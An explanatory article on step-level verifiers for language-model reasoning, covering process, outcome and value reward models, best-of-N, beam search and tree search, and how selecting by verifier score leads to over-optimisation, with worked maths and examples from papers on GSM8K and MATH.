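# Step-level verifiers under heavy search in formal and informal domains

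## Step-level verifiers, search, and formal versus informal checking

A step-level verifier is a program that checks or scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning, such as the lines of a solution to a maths problem. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, which is called the generator in this role. Generators tend to make different mistakes on different attempts. A common remedy is to have the generator produce many attempts, or many versions of each step, and use the verifier's scores to choose which to keep. Researchers call these methods "test-time scaling" because they leave the generator unchanged and use the extra computation to produce and compare candidates while answering.

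Some verifiers are exact programs that apply fixed rules. Many others are neural networks trained on examples of good and bad steps, and these are sometimes wrong. A search over four thousand candidates gives such a network many more chances to make a mistake than a search over four, and choosing the highest score tends to select candidates the network has overrated. How much harm this does depends on what the score means, where the search uses it, and whether an exact program also checks the result.

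### One solution, three kinds of score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its marking of steps with a short algebra problem: find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. Calling the numerator x gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Suppose the generator makes a mistake when multiplying out the bracket and ends with x = 7. The scores below are invented, but they show the pattern that well-behaved verifiers would produce.

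| Step | PRM score | OVM score |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| x = 7 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An outcome reward model (ORM) would give the finished solution a single score, perhaps 0.06, that doesn't show where the error is. To train one, researchers sample many solutions, mark each right or wrong by its final answer, and fit a network to predict the mark. Because the mark depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the correct answer, 14, through bad algebra is still marked right.

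A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step. In the table, its scores stay high until the mistaken step and then drop sharply, which locates the error.

The outcome value model (OVM) also scores partial solutions, but its score estimates the probability that the generator, continuing from that point, will reach the right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) showed that training such a model does not require labels for individual steps. Every step of a sampled solution gets the label of its final answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If ten samples share the same first three lines and seven of them reach the right answer, the network has to give those lines a single score v, and its squared-error loss on them is 7(v − 1)² + 3v². This loss is smallest at v = 0.7, the share of successes. In general, the best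 score for a partial solution is the average label of the samples that begin with it, which estimates the probability of a right answer. The estimate is only as good as the sampling, and long solutions rarely share their exact wording, so in practice the network has to generalise between similar beginnings.

The distinction between an ORM and an OVM is not sharp. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained their ORM with the outcome label on every step, so anyone who reads its score partway through a solution is using it as an OVM.

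### "Correct" and "still reachable"

A step score can mean that the step is correct, or that a right answer is still reachable from it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name PRM for models that estimate correctness and call models that estimate reachability value models. The two estimates usually agree, as in the table, but a right answer can still be reachable after an incorrect step or unlikely to be reached after a correct one.

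Suppose the generator squares both sides of 5x = 2(3x − 7). The step is correct, because every x that satisfies the old equation satisfies the new one. But the squared equation has two roots, 14 and 14/11, and only 14 solves the original problem. A generator that doesn't test its roots may give the wrong one, so the forecast of reaching the right answer drops even though the step is correct. A generator can also reach the right answer after a wrong step. Suppose it mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7 and gets x = 7. If it checks its answer in the original problem, it finds 7/14 instead of 2/5, goes back and finishes with 14.

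A step is called viable if a correct solution can still be reached from it, and a search has to preserve viability. Taken literally, this is a weak condition, because a generator can always discard its work and start again. Estimating the probability of reaching a correct solution helps, but that probability depends on the generator as well as the step, since a stronger generator recovers from more mistakes. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object to treating it as a measure of correctness, because whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues it. Another way to tighten the condition is to rule out undoing the step. Uesato and colleagues asked human markers to find the first step where the information was wrong, or after which the correct solution could not be reached without undoing that step. Their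 label therefore combines correctness and viability.

Papers differ on how to label the steps that follow a mistake. For example, x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7 even if that equation is itself wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of such later steps as ill-defined and instead labels the whole solution so far, which stays wrong after the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on labels only up to the first incorrect step. By contrast, the marking rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake. The choice matters in a search because a verifier that rejects every solution containing a mistake will discard the careful generator's repaired solution along with the unrepaired ones.

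The meaning of a process reward model (PRM) score depends on the labels used to train the model, and readers can't infer it from the name alone. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature also uses "PRM" for models that behave like value functions.

### Where step labels come from

Human markers are the most direct source of step labels. To build PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but poor suggestion. The training set holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team deliberately showed the markers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. These are false accepts, bad candidates that the verifier passes or ranks high, and each had to contain at least one step the PRM had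 misjudged.

Marking at this scale is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the markers with rollouts. From a given step, a model called the completer finishes the solution N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both measure how likely the step is to lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct, so a PRM trained on them is closer to an OVM than its name implies. Xie and colleagues note that a wrong step scores too high when the completer later corrects it, and a right step scores too low when the completer later makes a mistake.

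Rollout labels are also statistically noisy. If the completer succeeds from a given step one time in ten, the probability that at least one of 8 rollouts succeeds, making the hard label 1, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With 16 rollouts it is about 81%, so the same step is labeled "good" more often just because more samples were drawn. Soft labels avoid this bias but still vary from sample to sample. If the true success rate is one half, the fraction observed in 8 rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.18. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this noise by training on the count itself, K successes out of N, so that their model can output both an estimate and a measure of its reliability.

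The remaining common source of step labels is a second language model acting as judge, which marks each step of a solution. This requires no answer key and aims at correctness directly, but the judge's mistakes end up in the labels. Zhang and colleagues combine the judge with rollouts and keep a solution for training only if both methods place the first error at the same step. Gadetsky and colleagues insert "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps and use the probability that a language model assigns to each mark instead of a written verdict. They then train a PRM towards the most plausible position of the first error.

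Trained verifiers also differ in their output. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which score a step directly, from generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step before scoring it.

### Three search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a verifier:

1. Sample N complete solutions independently.
2. Score each one.
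3. Return the solution with the highest score.

The verifier's score is used once, at the end. An ORM produces a single score, but a PRM scores each step, so its scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest.

Step-level beam search brings the verifier in while the solutions are still growing. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe, it runs as follows:

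1. The generator writes K candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the b highest-scoring survive.
3. The generator writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the b surviving solutions are complete.

With K = 16 and b = 4, every round permanently discards twelve partial solutions. If these include all the viable ones, the search can recover only if the generator later corrects the mistakes in a surviving one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also describes a variant, lookahead search, in which the generator continues each candidate for a few more steps and the verifier scores the result. This uses more compute but should make the score a better guide, provided the verifier is accurate.

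Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree of partial solutions and decides where to spend effort next. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, give its four phases:

1. Select: walk down from the problem to the edge of the tree, favouring branches with high average scores but leaving some room for little-visited ones.
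2. Expand: have the generator add new steps there.
3. Roll out: let the generator finish a solution from a new step.
4. Backpropagate: score the finished solution and update the averages and visit counts of every step on the path to it.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. In this version the PRM scores only finished solutions, and the search averages those scores to value the earlier steps. In other versions the verifier also scores partial solutions. In both cases the search explores a low-scoring branch less often but doesn't delete it, so it can return later to a step that looked poor at first.

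### Coverage, selection and search pressure

A search can fail because the generator never produced a correct solution, or because it produced one that the verifier did not select. Coverage measures only the generator's performance, as the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, whether or not the search returns it. If a generator solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts include a success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A user who receives only one of those hundred solutions benefits only if the verifier can identify a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) therefore equates coverage with the performance of a perfect verifier, which real accuracy can match but not exceed.

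In best-of-N, generation failures can be cleanly separated from selection failures because the verifier has no influence on what the generator samples. They are harder to separate in beam search, where early pruning determines which solutions are ever generated, so a bad verifier lowers coverage as well as making the final choice worse. Yu, Li and Wang separate them by examining the steps of the search. They attribute a failure to generation if no candidate was viable at some step, and to selection if viable candidates existed but the verifier's ranking eliminated them all.

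A false reject occurs when the verifier fails a good candidate or ranks it low. This may be harmless in best-of-N, since another correct solution can still rank first. It can be more harmful in beam search, where rejecting the only viable partial solution in the first round can leave the search unable to solve the problem.

Search pressure is how strongly a procedure selects on the verifier's score. It grows with the number of candidates compared and the number of selection rounds. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, treat a single sample as zero search pressure because it involves no selection. In their beam search, k partial solutions each receive k continuations, so every round compares k² candidates. With k = 4 and ten rounds, the search selects from 16 candidates ten times, whereas best-of-16 does so once. Two searches that return the same number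 of finished solutions can therefore apply very different amounts of search pressure. Keeping more candidates per round reduces the pressure, and near-identical candidates add less of it than the same number of distinct ones.

### Three grades of checking

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle provide the strictest checking, covering every step and the proof as a whole. The user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if it follows from the rules of the logic. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Lean's compiler also reports where a faulty proof fails, and *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) turns those reports into step labels for training a verifier. A partial proof can consist entirely of valid steps and still lead nowhere, so proof search also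 needs a way to estimate which partial proofs are promising.

At the middle grade, a program can check only the rules of the task or the final answer. In the Game of 24, one of the test tasks in the original OVM paper, the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Opening with 10 + 13 = 23 is legal, so a program that checks the rules accepts it, even though no combination of 4, 9 and 23 makes 24.

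School and competition maths with an answer key also belongs here, although the search normally can't use the key as it can use a puzzle's rules. Researchers normally keep the answer key and use it to label training data and grade the result afterwards. If the search had the key, it could return the first matching answer, and its accuracy would equal its coverage. The key also checks only the final answer, so a solution with flawed algebra and the right number passes.

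The third grade of checking relies on judgement alone. No program can establish by rule whether a proof written in English is complete or an experiment is well designed. *BioPRM* (2026), a trained verifier for biological laboratory protocols, sorts errors into categories such as wrong actions, objects and parameters. Whether a given incubation time is wrong depends on knowledge of biology that no rulebook contains. If the people or models grading the final result miss the same errors as the verifier, a search can exploit those errors and still be measured as a success.

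"Formal" here describes the check, not the subject. The fraction problem above can be checked at any of the three grades: with a Lean proof that x must be 14, by comparing a number with an answer key, or by having a teacher mark a page of algebra. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses a language model to restate school word problems for Isabelle, so even elementary problems get the strictest kind of check. Checking a prose proof in abstract algebra relies on judgement until someone translates the proof into a formal language.

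## Why picking the highest score can pick the verifier's mistakes

Choosing the highest score favours candidates the verifier has overrated, so the winner is, on average, worse than its score implies. Whether a wider search also returns worse solutions than a narrower one depends on the kind of errors the verifier makes.

### One correct candidate and many wrong ones

Dalal and colleagues analyse a single round of beam search. They treat each candidate's score as its true quality plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Exactly one of the n candidates is correct. The other n − 1 are equally bad, and the correct one's true quality is higher than theirs by Δ.

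The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, which averages zero. The wrong candidates get n − 1 draws, and one lucky draw is enough to win the round. For large n, the luckiest of them averages about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is roughly 2.1σ in a pool of 10, 3.0σ in a pool of 100 and 4.3σ in a pool of 10,000. The bonus grows slowly but without limit, so it eventually overtakes any fixed gap Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the maximum useful pool:

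n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

| Quality gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Maximum useful pool (n̂) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | 2,982 |

Halving a verifier's noise moves it from the second row to the fourth and increases the useful pool from 8 candidates to nearly 3,000. Dalal and colleagues conclude that improving the verifier helps far more than widening the beam, and that searching beyond n̂ should make results worse.

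The first conclusion is sound, but the second needs care because the square-root expression overstates the bonus in pools of ordinary size. With a gap of 3σ, the expression gives 90 as the number of wrong candidates needed for the luckiest one to catch up on average, but the actual number is between 400 and 500. Dalal and colleagues also describe their limit as conservative, because a beam keeps several candidates and the correct one need not rank first.

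Under these assumptions, picking the highest score is more accurate than picking at random at every pool size, including sizes above n̂. In a pool of 91 with a gap of 3σ, for example, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 69% of the time, while a random pick would be right about 1% of the time. Accuracy falls as the pool grows only because every added candidate is assumed to be wrong.

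### When correct candidates keep arriving

That assumption can hold in a round of beam search where only one viable partial solution remains, but not in best-of-N, where the generator draws every sample from the same distribution. If 1% of its solutions are correct, a pool of 10,000 contains about a hundred correct ones, and each has its own chance of a lucky score.

Suppose a share p of all samples is correct, and keep the same normal noise. If wrong candidates have quality 0 and correct ones have quality Δ, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a candidate with score s is correct:

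odds = p/(1 − p) × exp((Δs − Δ²/2)/σ²)

These odds rise with the score and have no upper limit. With p = 1% and Δ = 2σ, a candidate scoring 2σ has a 7% chance of being correct. At 4σ the chance is 80%, and at 5σ it is 97%. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, and pool size doesn't affect the odds once the score is fixed, so the winner's chance of being correct rises toward 100% as n grows. Wider search always helps here, even though the noise is the same as in the analysis by Dalal and colleagues.

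Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a similar result for quality that varies by degrees. If quality and noise are independent and both normal, each extra point of score brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, on average half of each extra point of score comes from better quality and half from verifier error. The score overstates the improvement, but expected quality never falls. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

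Over-optimisation occurs when the verifier's score rises but real quality stays the same or falls. Independent, normally distributed noise in the score cannot cause this for long if the search keeps producing correct candidates, so a lasting fall in quality requires a different kind of error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

To reach a very high score, a wrong candidate needs a larger error in its favor than a correct one does. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error is far less likely, which helps keep wrong candidates from the top of the ranking. This is no longer true if the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If an error of 20 points is almost as common as an error of 18, a correct candidate's two-point advantage makes almost no difference at the top of the ranking.

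Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tail of the score's errors. They model a score as true quality plus an independent error and keep only the candidates above a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the average quality of the remaining candidates returns to that of unselected ones if the errors have a heavy enough tail compared with quality. Average quality instead rises without limit if the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed errors, a search can therefore improve results at first and later lose the whole gain.

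El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the errors. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) specifies that over-optimising is harmful when further optimisation lowers the expected value of the true goal. A search in the harmful range can therefore still do better than a single sample, because the expected value is falling from a peak above the single-sample level.

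For selection to do worse than a single sample, large errors must also be linked to bad candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example where the size of the error depends on the true goal, so that the largest errors tend to occur where its value is lowest. Optimisation lowers the true goal in this example, and does so faster when the tails are lighter. Tail weight alone therefore does not determine the result when errors and quality are linked.

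Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence on which case applies to real models. They examined two reward models trained on preferences between answers, rather than step-level verifiers. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model. An automated search for high-scoring text found only small gains, in strings that the chat model would almost never write. Both results point to light tails. But the favourable theorem also requires errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models don't meet that condition.

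Tail weight is an awkward test for a PRM because step scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so no error can be enormous. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking, which stretching the scale doesn't change. The share of correct solutions among the very highest scores is a more useful measure. If a PRM reliably gives 0.99 to a particular fallacy, that share can be low even if the rest of its errors are well behaved.

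### A mistake the verifier makes every time

Suppose that on some problem one sample in a thousand is a decoy, a wrong argument that the verifier scores above every correct solution. Scoring a decoy again doesn't help, because the verifier gives the same text the same score. The chance that a pool of N samples contains at least one decoy is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

Suppose also that the generator solves the problem on one attempt in ten and that the verifier makes no other mistakes. Best-of-N then succeeds when the pool contains a correct solution and no decoy, which has probability 0.999ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ.

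| Samples (N) | Pool contains a decoy | Coverage | Accuracy of the top-scoring solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| 45 | 4.4% | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Accuracy peaks near 45 samples and then collapses, even though almost every larger pool contains many correct solutions. The same verifier would do well in an ordinary test, because a random set of 500 samples contains no decoy 61% of the time, and a tester who found one could easily dismiss it as an isolated error.

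Real benchmarks mix many problems, which makes the decline in average accuracy less steep. If only one problem in five has decoys like these, the average falls towards 80% instead of zero and may look like a plateau. When decoys are rarer, the decline also starts at a larger N. If one sample in a million is a decoy, a pool of 1,000 contains a decoy only 0.1% of the time, so accuracy that is still rising at 1,000 samples is weak evidence of what will happen at a million.

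Gao and colleagues give a plausible explanation for such errors. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data, so the verifier learns to reward length. Selection then favours longer and longer answers, including ones so long that the extra length no longer makes them better. They call this extremal Goodhart, where selection pushes candidates outside the range the verifier was trained on and its score stops tracking quality.

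### Choosing again at every step

A step-level search is exposed to the verifier's errors in every round of selection. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this repeated selection in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They treat a partial solution's score as its true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. They first ask how often greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution at each step, picks a non-viable one.

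Their first theorem gives a minimum for that risk. Choose a cut-off score. The search must fail if every viable candidate falls below the cut-off and at least one non-viable candidate lands above it. With V viable and W non-viable candidates, the probability of failure is at least

Φ(a)ⱽ × [1 − Φ(a + g)ᵂ]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and g is the largest advantage, including bias, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one, in units of the noise. The number a sets the cut-off. The inequality holds for every a, so we can choose the value that gives the strongest bound. With g = 2 and only one viable candidate, the search fails at least 19% of the time with 16 candidates and at least 38% of the time with 64.

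A second theorem also accounts for the generator. If each continuation has a 10% chance of staying viable, a round of 4 candidates contains no viable one 66% of the time, and a round of 16 only 19% of the time. But the larger round also contains more non-viable candidates, each of which could get a high score by luck. Joo and Klabjan conclude that adding candidates may not fix over-optimisation, especially with a weak generator.

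Their theorems do not imply that widening a round must eventually hurt. If the share of viable candidates stays constant and those candidates keep a fixed advantage, the failure bound shrinks to zero as the number of candidates grows, for the same reason that best-of-N kept improving under normal noise. The risk they identify matters at the modest widths that are practical for search, and when viable steps are scarce.

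Deeper searches are more likely to fail, because the search has to keep a viable candidate at every step. If each step has at least a 2% risk of losing every viable candidate, the chance of getting through 30 steps is at most 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Joo and Klabjan count each failure as final, so the risk may build up more slowly with a generator that repairs its mistakes.

A wider beam offers some protection. A beam of width w loses every viable candidate only if at least w non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones in the same round. Suppose there are 15 non-viable candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so. A greedy search, which has width one, would then lose every viable candidate 54% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a beam of width four.

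That hundredfold improvement depends on the errors being independent. Candidates in a beam often continue the same partial solution and share most of their text, so misjudging one argument can raise the scores of four candidates at once. Joo and Klabjan state that their noise assumption excludes errors shared by similar candidates, and they design their search method partly to handle these errors.

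### Checkers that only pass or fail

Some verifiers accept or reject each candidate instead of scoring it, and the search stops at the first acceptance. With no scores to rank, the search can't favor a candidate whose score is high by luck, but each additional attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept an incorrect candidate.

A checker that looks almost perfect in a small search can be more likely than not to accept a false solution in a large one. If a checker accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000 and the generator cannot solve the problem, the chance that at least one false solution passes in N attempts is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ. This is 0.3% for 32 attempts and 56% for 8,192.

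If the generator does sometimes succeed, correct and false solutions compete to be accepted first. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and suppose it never rejects a correct one. The probability that an accepted solution is correct, called precision, is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With f at one in 10,000, precision is 99.9% if the generator's success rate per attempt, p, is one in ten. It drops to 50% if p is one in 10,000, and to about 1% if p is one in a million. Precision does not depend on the number of attempts, so a larger budget makes the search more likely to return something, but on a given problem it does not make the returned solution more likely to be correct. People tend to spend large budgets on hard problems, where p is small and a given f lowers precision the most.

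In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue from this ceiling that if a strong generator's first attempt is correct more often than a weak generator's accepted attempts, the weak generator cannot match the strong one's accuracy, however many attempts it makes.

They tested the argument on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests (small checks that run a program on sample inputs) as the verifier, and much larger test suites to determine whether a program was correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. One generated program also converted every number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

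Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger test suites more often. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that these models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. The precision formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. If two generators' wrong programs are accepted at the same rate f, the generator with the lower p has lower precision.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that, although each problem's precision is constant, the share of false accepts rises with the number of attempts because easy problems leave the search early. In their example, which uses values based on Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of attempts are correct on the 58% of tasks that are easy for the model, and 13% are correct on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

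On these figures, a single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. About 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% of those accepted on the second. With unlimited attempts, coverage reaches 100%, but overall accuracy rises only from 56% to 72%. Resampling is worthwhile here if a false accept is no worse than a failure to answer. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false accept at four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

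A sound checker, which never accepts a violation of its rules, has f = 0 and so has 100% precision for any p above zero. Stroebl and colleagues put proof checkers in this class. False rejects then only add attempts, and more search can only help unless the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem. This holds as long as obeying the rules is the same as solving the problem.

### The first careful measurements

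Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022, but collecting enough human judgements to trace it in detail was too expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to compare pairs of answers to everyday instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they ran best-of-n with a proxy as the verifier and recorded the gold score of each winning answer.

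To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the answers that best-of-n returns with those the generator writes unaided. Let u be the fraction of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

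KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It depends only on n, so it measures search pressure and not whether the search found anything good.

The gold score first rose and then fell as n increased. With d standing for the square root of the KL distance, the curves fitted the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where the generator's average answer has score 0, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction in a search of 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL distance. Because the distance is roughly logarithmic in n, the decline is very slow in terms of samples: a curve that peaks at n = 32 gets back to its starting level only at about n = 60,000.

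Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A larger generator gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mostly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal noise would have let the gold score keep rising, but Dalal and colleagues cite the same fall as consistent with their own noise bonus. The first explanation fits better, because best-of-n keeps adding good answers as well as bad ones. The gold judge is itself a reward model, so the curves cannot show errors that it shares with the proxies.

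*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, so removing the separate reward model did not remove the over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove one for a simplified model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL distance. Once K exceeds about ln M, further search cannot raise the limit. The theorem explains why there is a ceiling, but not why quality should fall after reaching it.

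The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and ln M explained 99.0%, so the data support logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact square root. Under either rule, the limit rises slowly with more data. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by a factor of only about 1.4 under the square-root rule.

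Best-of-N can still be a good method at moderate sizes. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that with a well-chosen N it is optimal for win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the selected answer to a reference answer. They note that earlier theory showed the same for tasks where answers are only right or wrong. In both cases, too large an N can still make the result worse, and choosing N well requires test problems on which the true quality of the answers can be measured.

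## Ranking complete maths solutions by their step scores

Maths problems with an answer key are convenient for testing best-of-N because a program can grade the top-ranked solution by its final answer. Accuracy peaked and then fell in one well-known experiment of this kind, but kept rising in another.

### A peak at 400 samples and a rise to 1,860

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model of the same size to predict that mark after every token (a word or part of a word), which makes it an early outcome value model (OVM).

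On the test problems, accuracy rose until the pool reached 400 solutions and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefits of search. They got better results by letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples. This would be expected if a few wrong solutions rank at the very top of a large pool, because wrong solutions with different answers rarely outvote the correct ones just below them.

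Lightman and colleagues later ran the same kind of search on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with a generator and verifiers fine-tuned from GPT-4. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM's top-ranked solution had the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM's. Majority voting, which uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer, scored 69.6%. The PRM led no matter how many solutions per problem were searched, and its lead widened as that number grew.

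One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it on 0.1% of attempts, so the pool contained only about two correct solutions, and the PRM ranked one of them first. A verifier that gave a high score to one wrong solution in every thousand samples would probably have failed here. The team chose this example for display, so it shows that the PRM could find a rare correct solution but not how often it did.

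### Why only one curve turned

The two experiments used different problems, models and labels, so comparing their curves explains little. The later experiment allows a cleaner comparison, because Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM in nearly the same way as the 2021 verifier and had it rank the same pools of solutions as the PRM. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, while the PRM's held steady. Both verifiers started from GPT-4, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

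Those data differed in both the labels and the choice of solutions. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of the human markers. At N = 500, verifiers trained on the PRM's step labels did best, followed by those trained on its labels for whole solutions, and then those trained on labels from the answer key. The answer-key labels count faulty solutions as correct if they reach the right answer.

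The choice of which solutions to label probably mattered too. Most of the team's labels came from ten rounds of marking wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly, with the PRM retrained between rounds. Best-of-N would have wrongly picked many of these solutions, so each round corrected errors that a search had just found. In the small-scale experiments, favouring convincing wrong solutions improved accuracy as much as using about 2.6 times as much training data. That estimate comes from a single pool size, so it doesn't show whether this training lets the pool grow larger before accuracy starts to fall.

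The rule for combining step scores had little effect. Multiplying the scores gave 78.2% and taking the lowest gave 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

Average accuracy on a test set with many hard problems can also rise while accuracy on its easy problems falls. If a generator solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, coverage rises from 33% at 400 samples to 84% at 1,860. If it solves a problem once in twenty attempts, coverage is already above 99% at 100 samples, and a larger pool adds almost nothing except new mistakes. In the MATH experiment, extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth of the problems.

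The PRM's curve most likely kept rising because the PRM had better labels and was trained on its own mistakes. But the curve ends at 1,860 solutions, less than five times the 400 at which the earlier verifier's curve peaked, and a verifier that makes fewer errors may peak later.

The PRM still made mistakes. It accepted one solution that moved the term 12x to the left side of an equation without removing it from the right. In another problem, Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag and Bob then returns one at random. The PRM accepted a count of five ways to end with matching bags, but the correct count is ten because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from each time. Both steps read naturally, and spotting the error requires redoing the algebra or the count.

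### Turning step scores into one score

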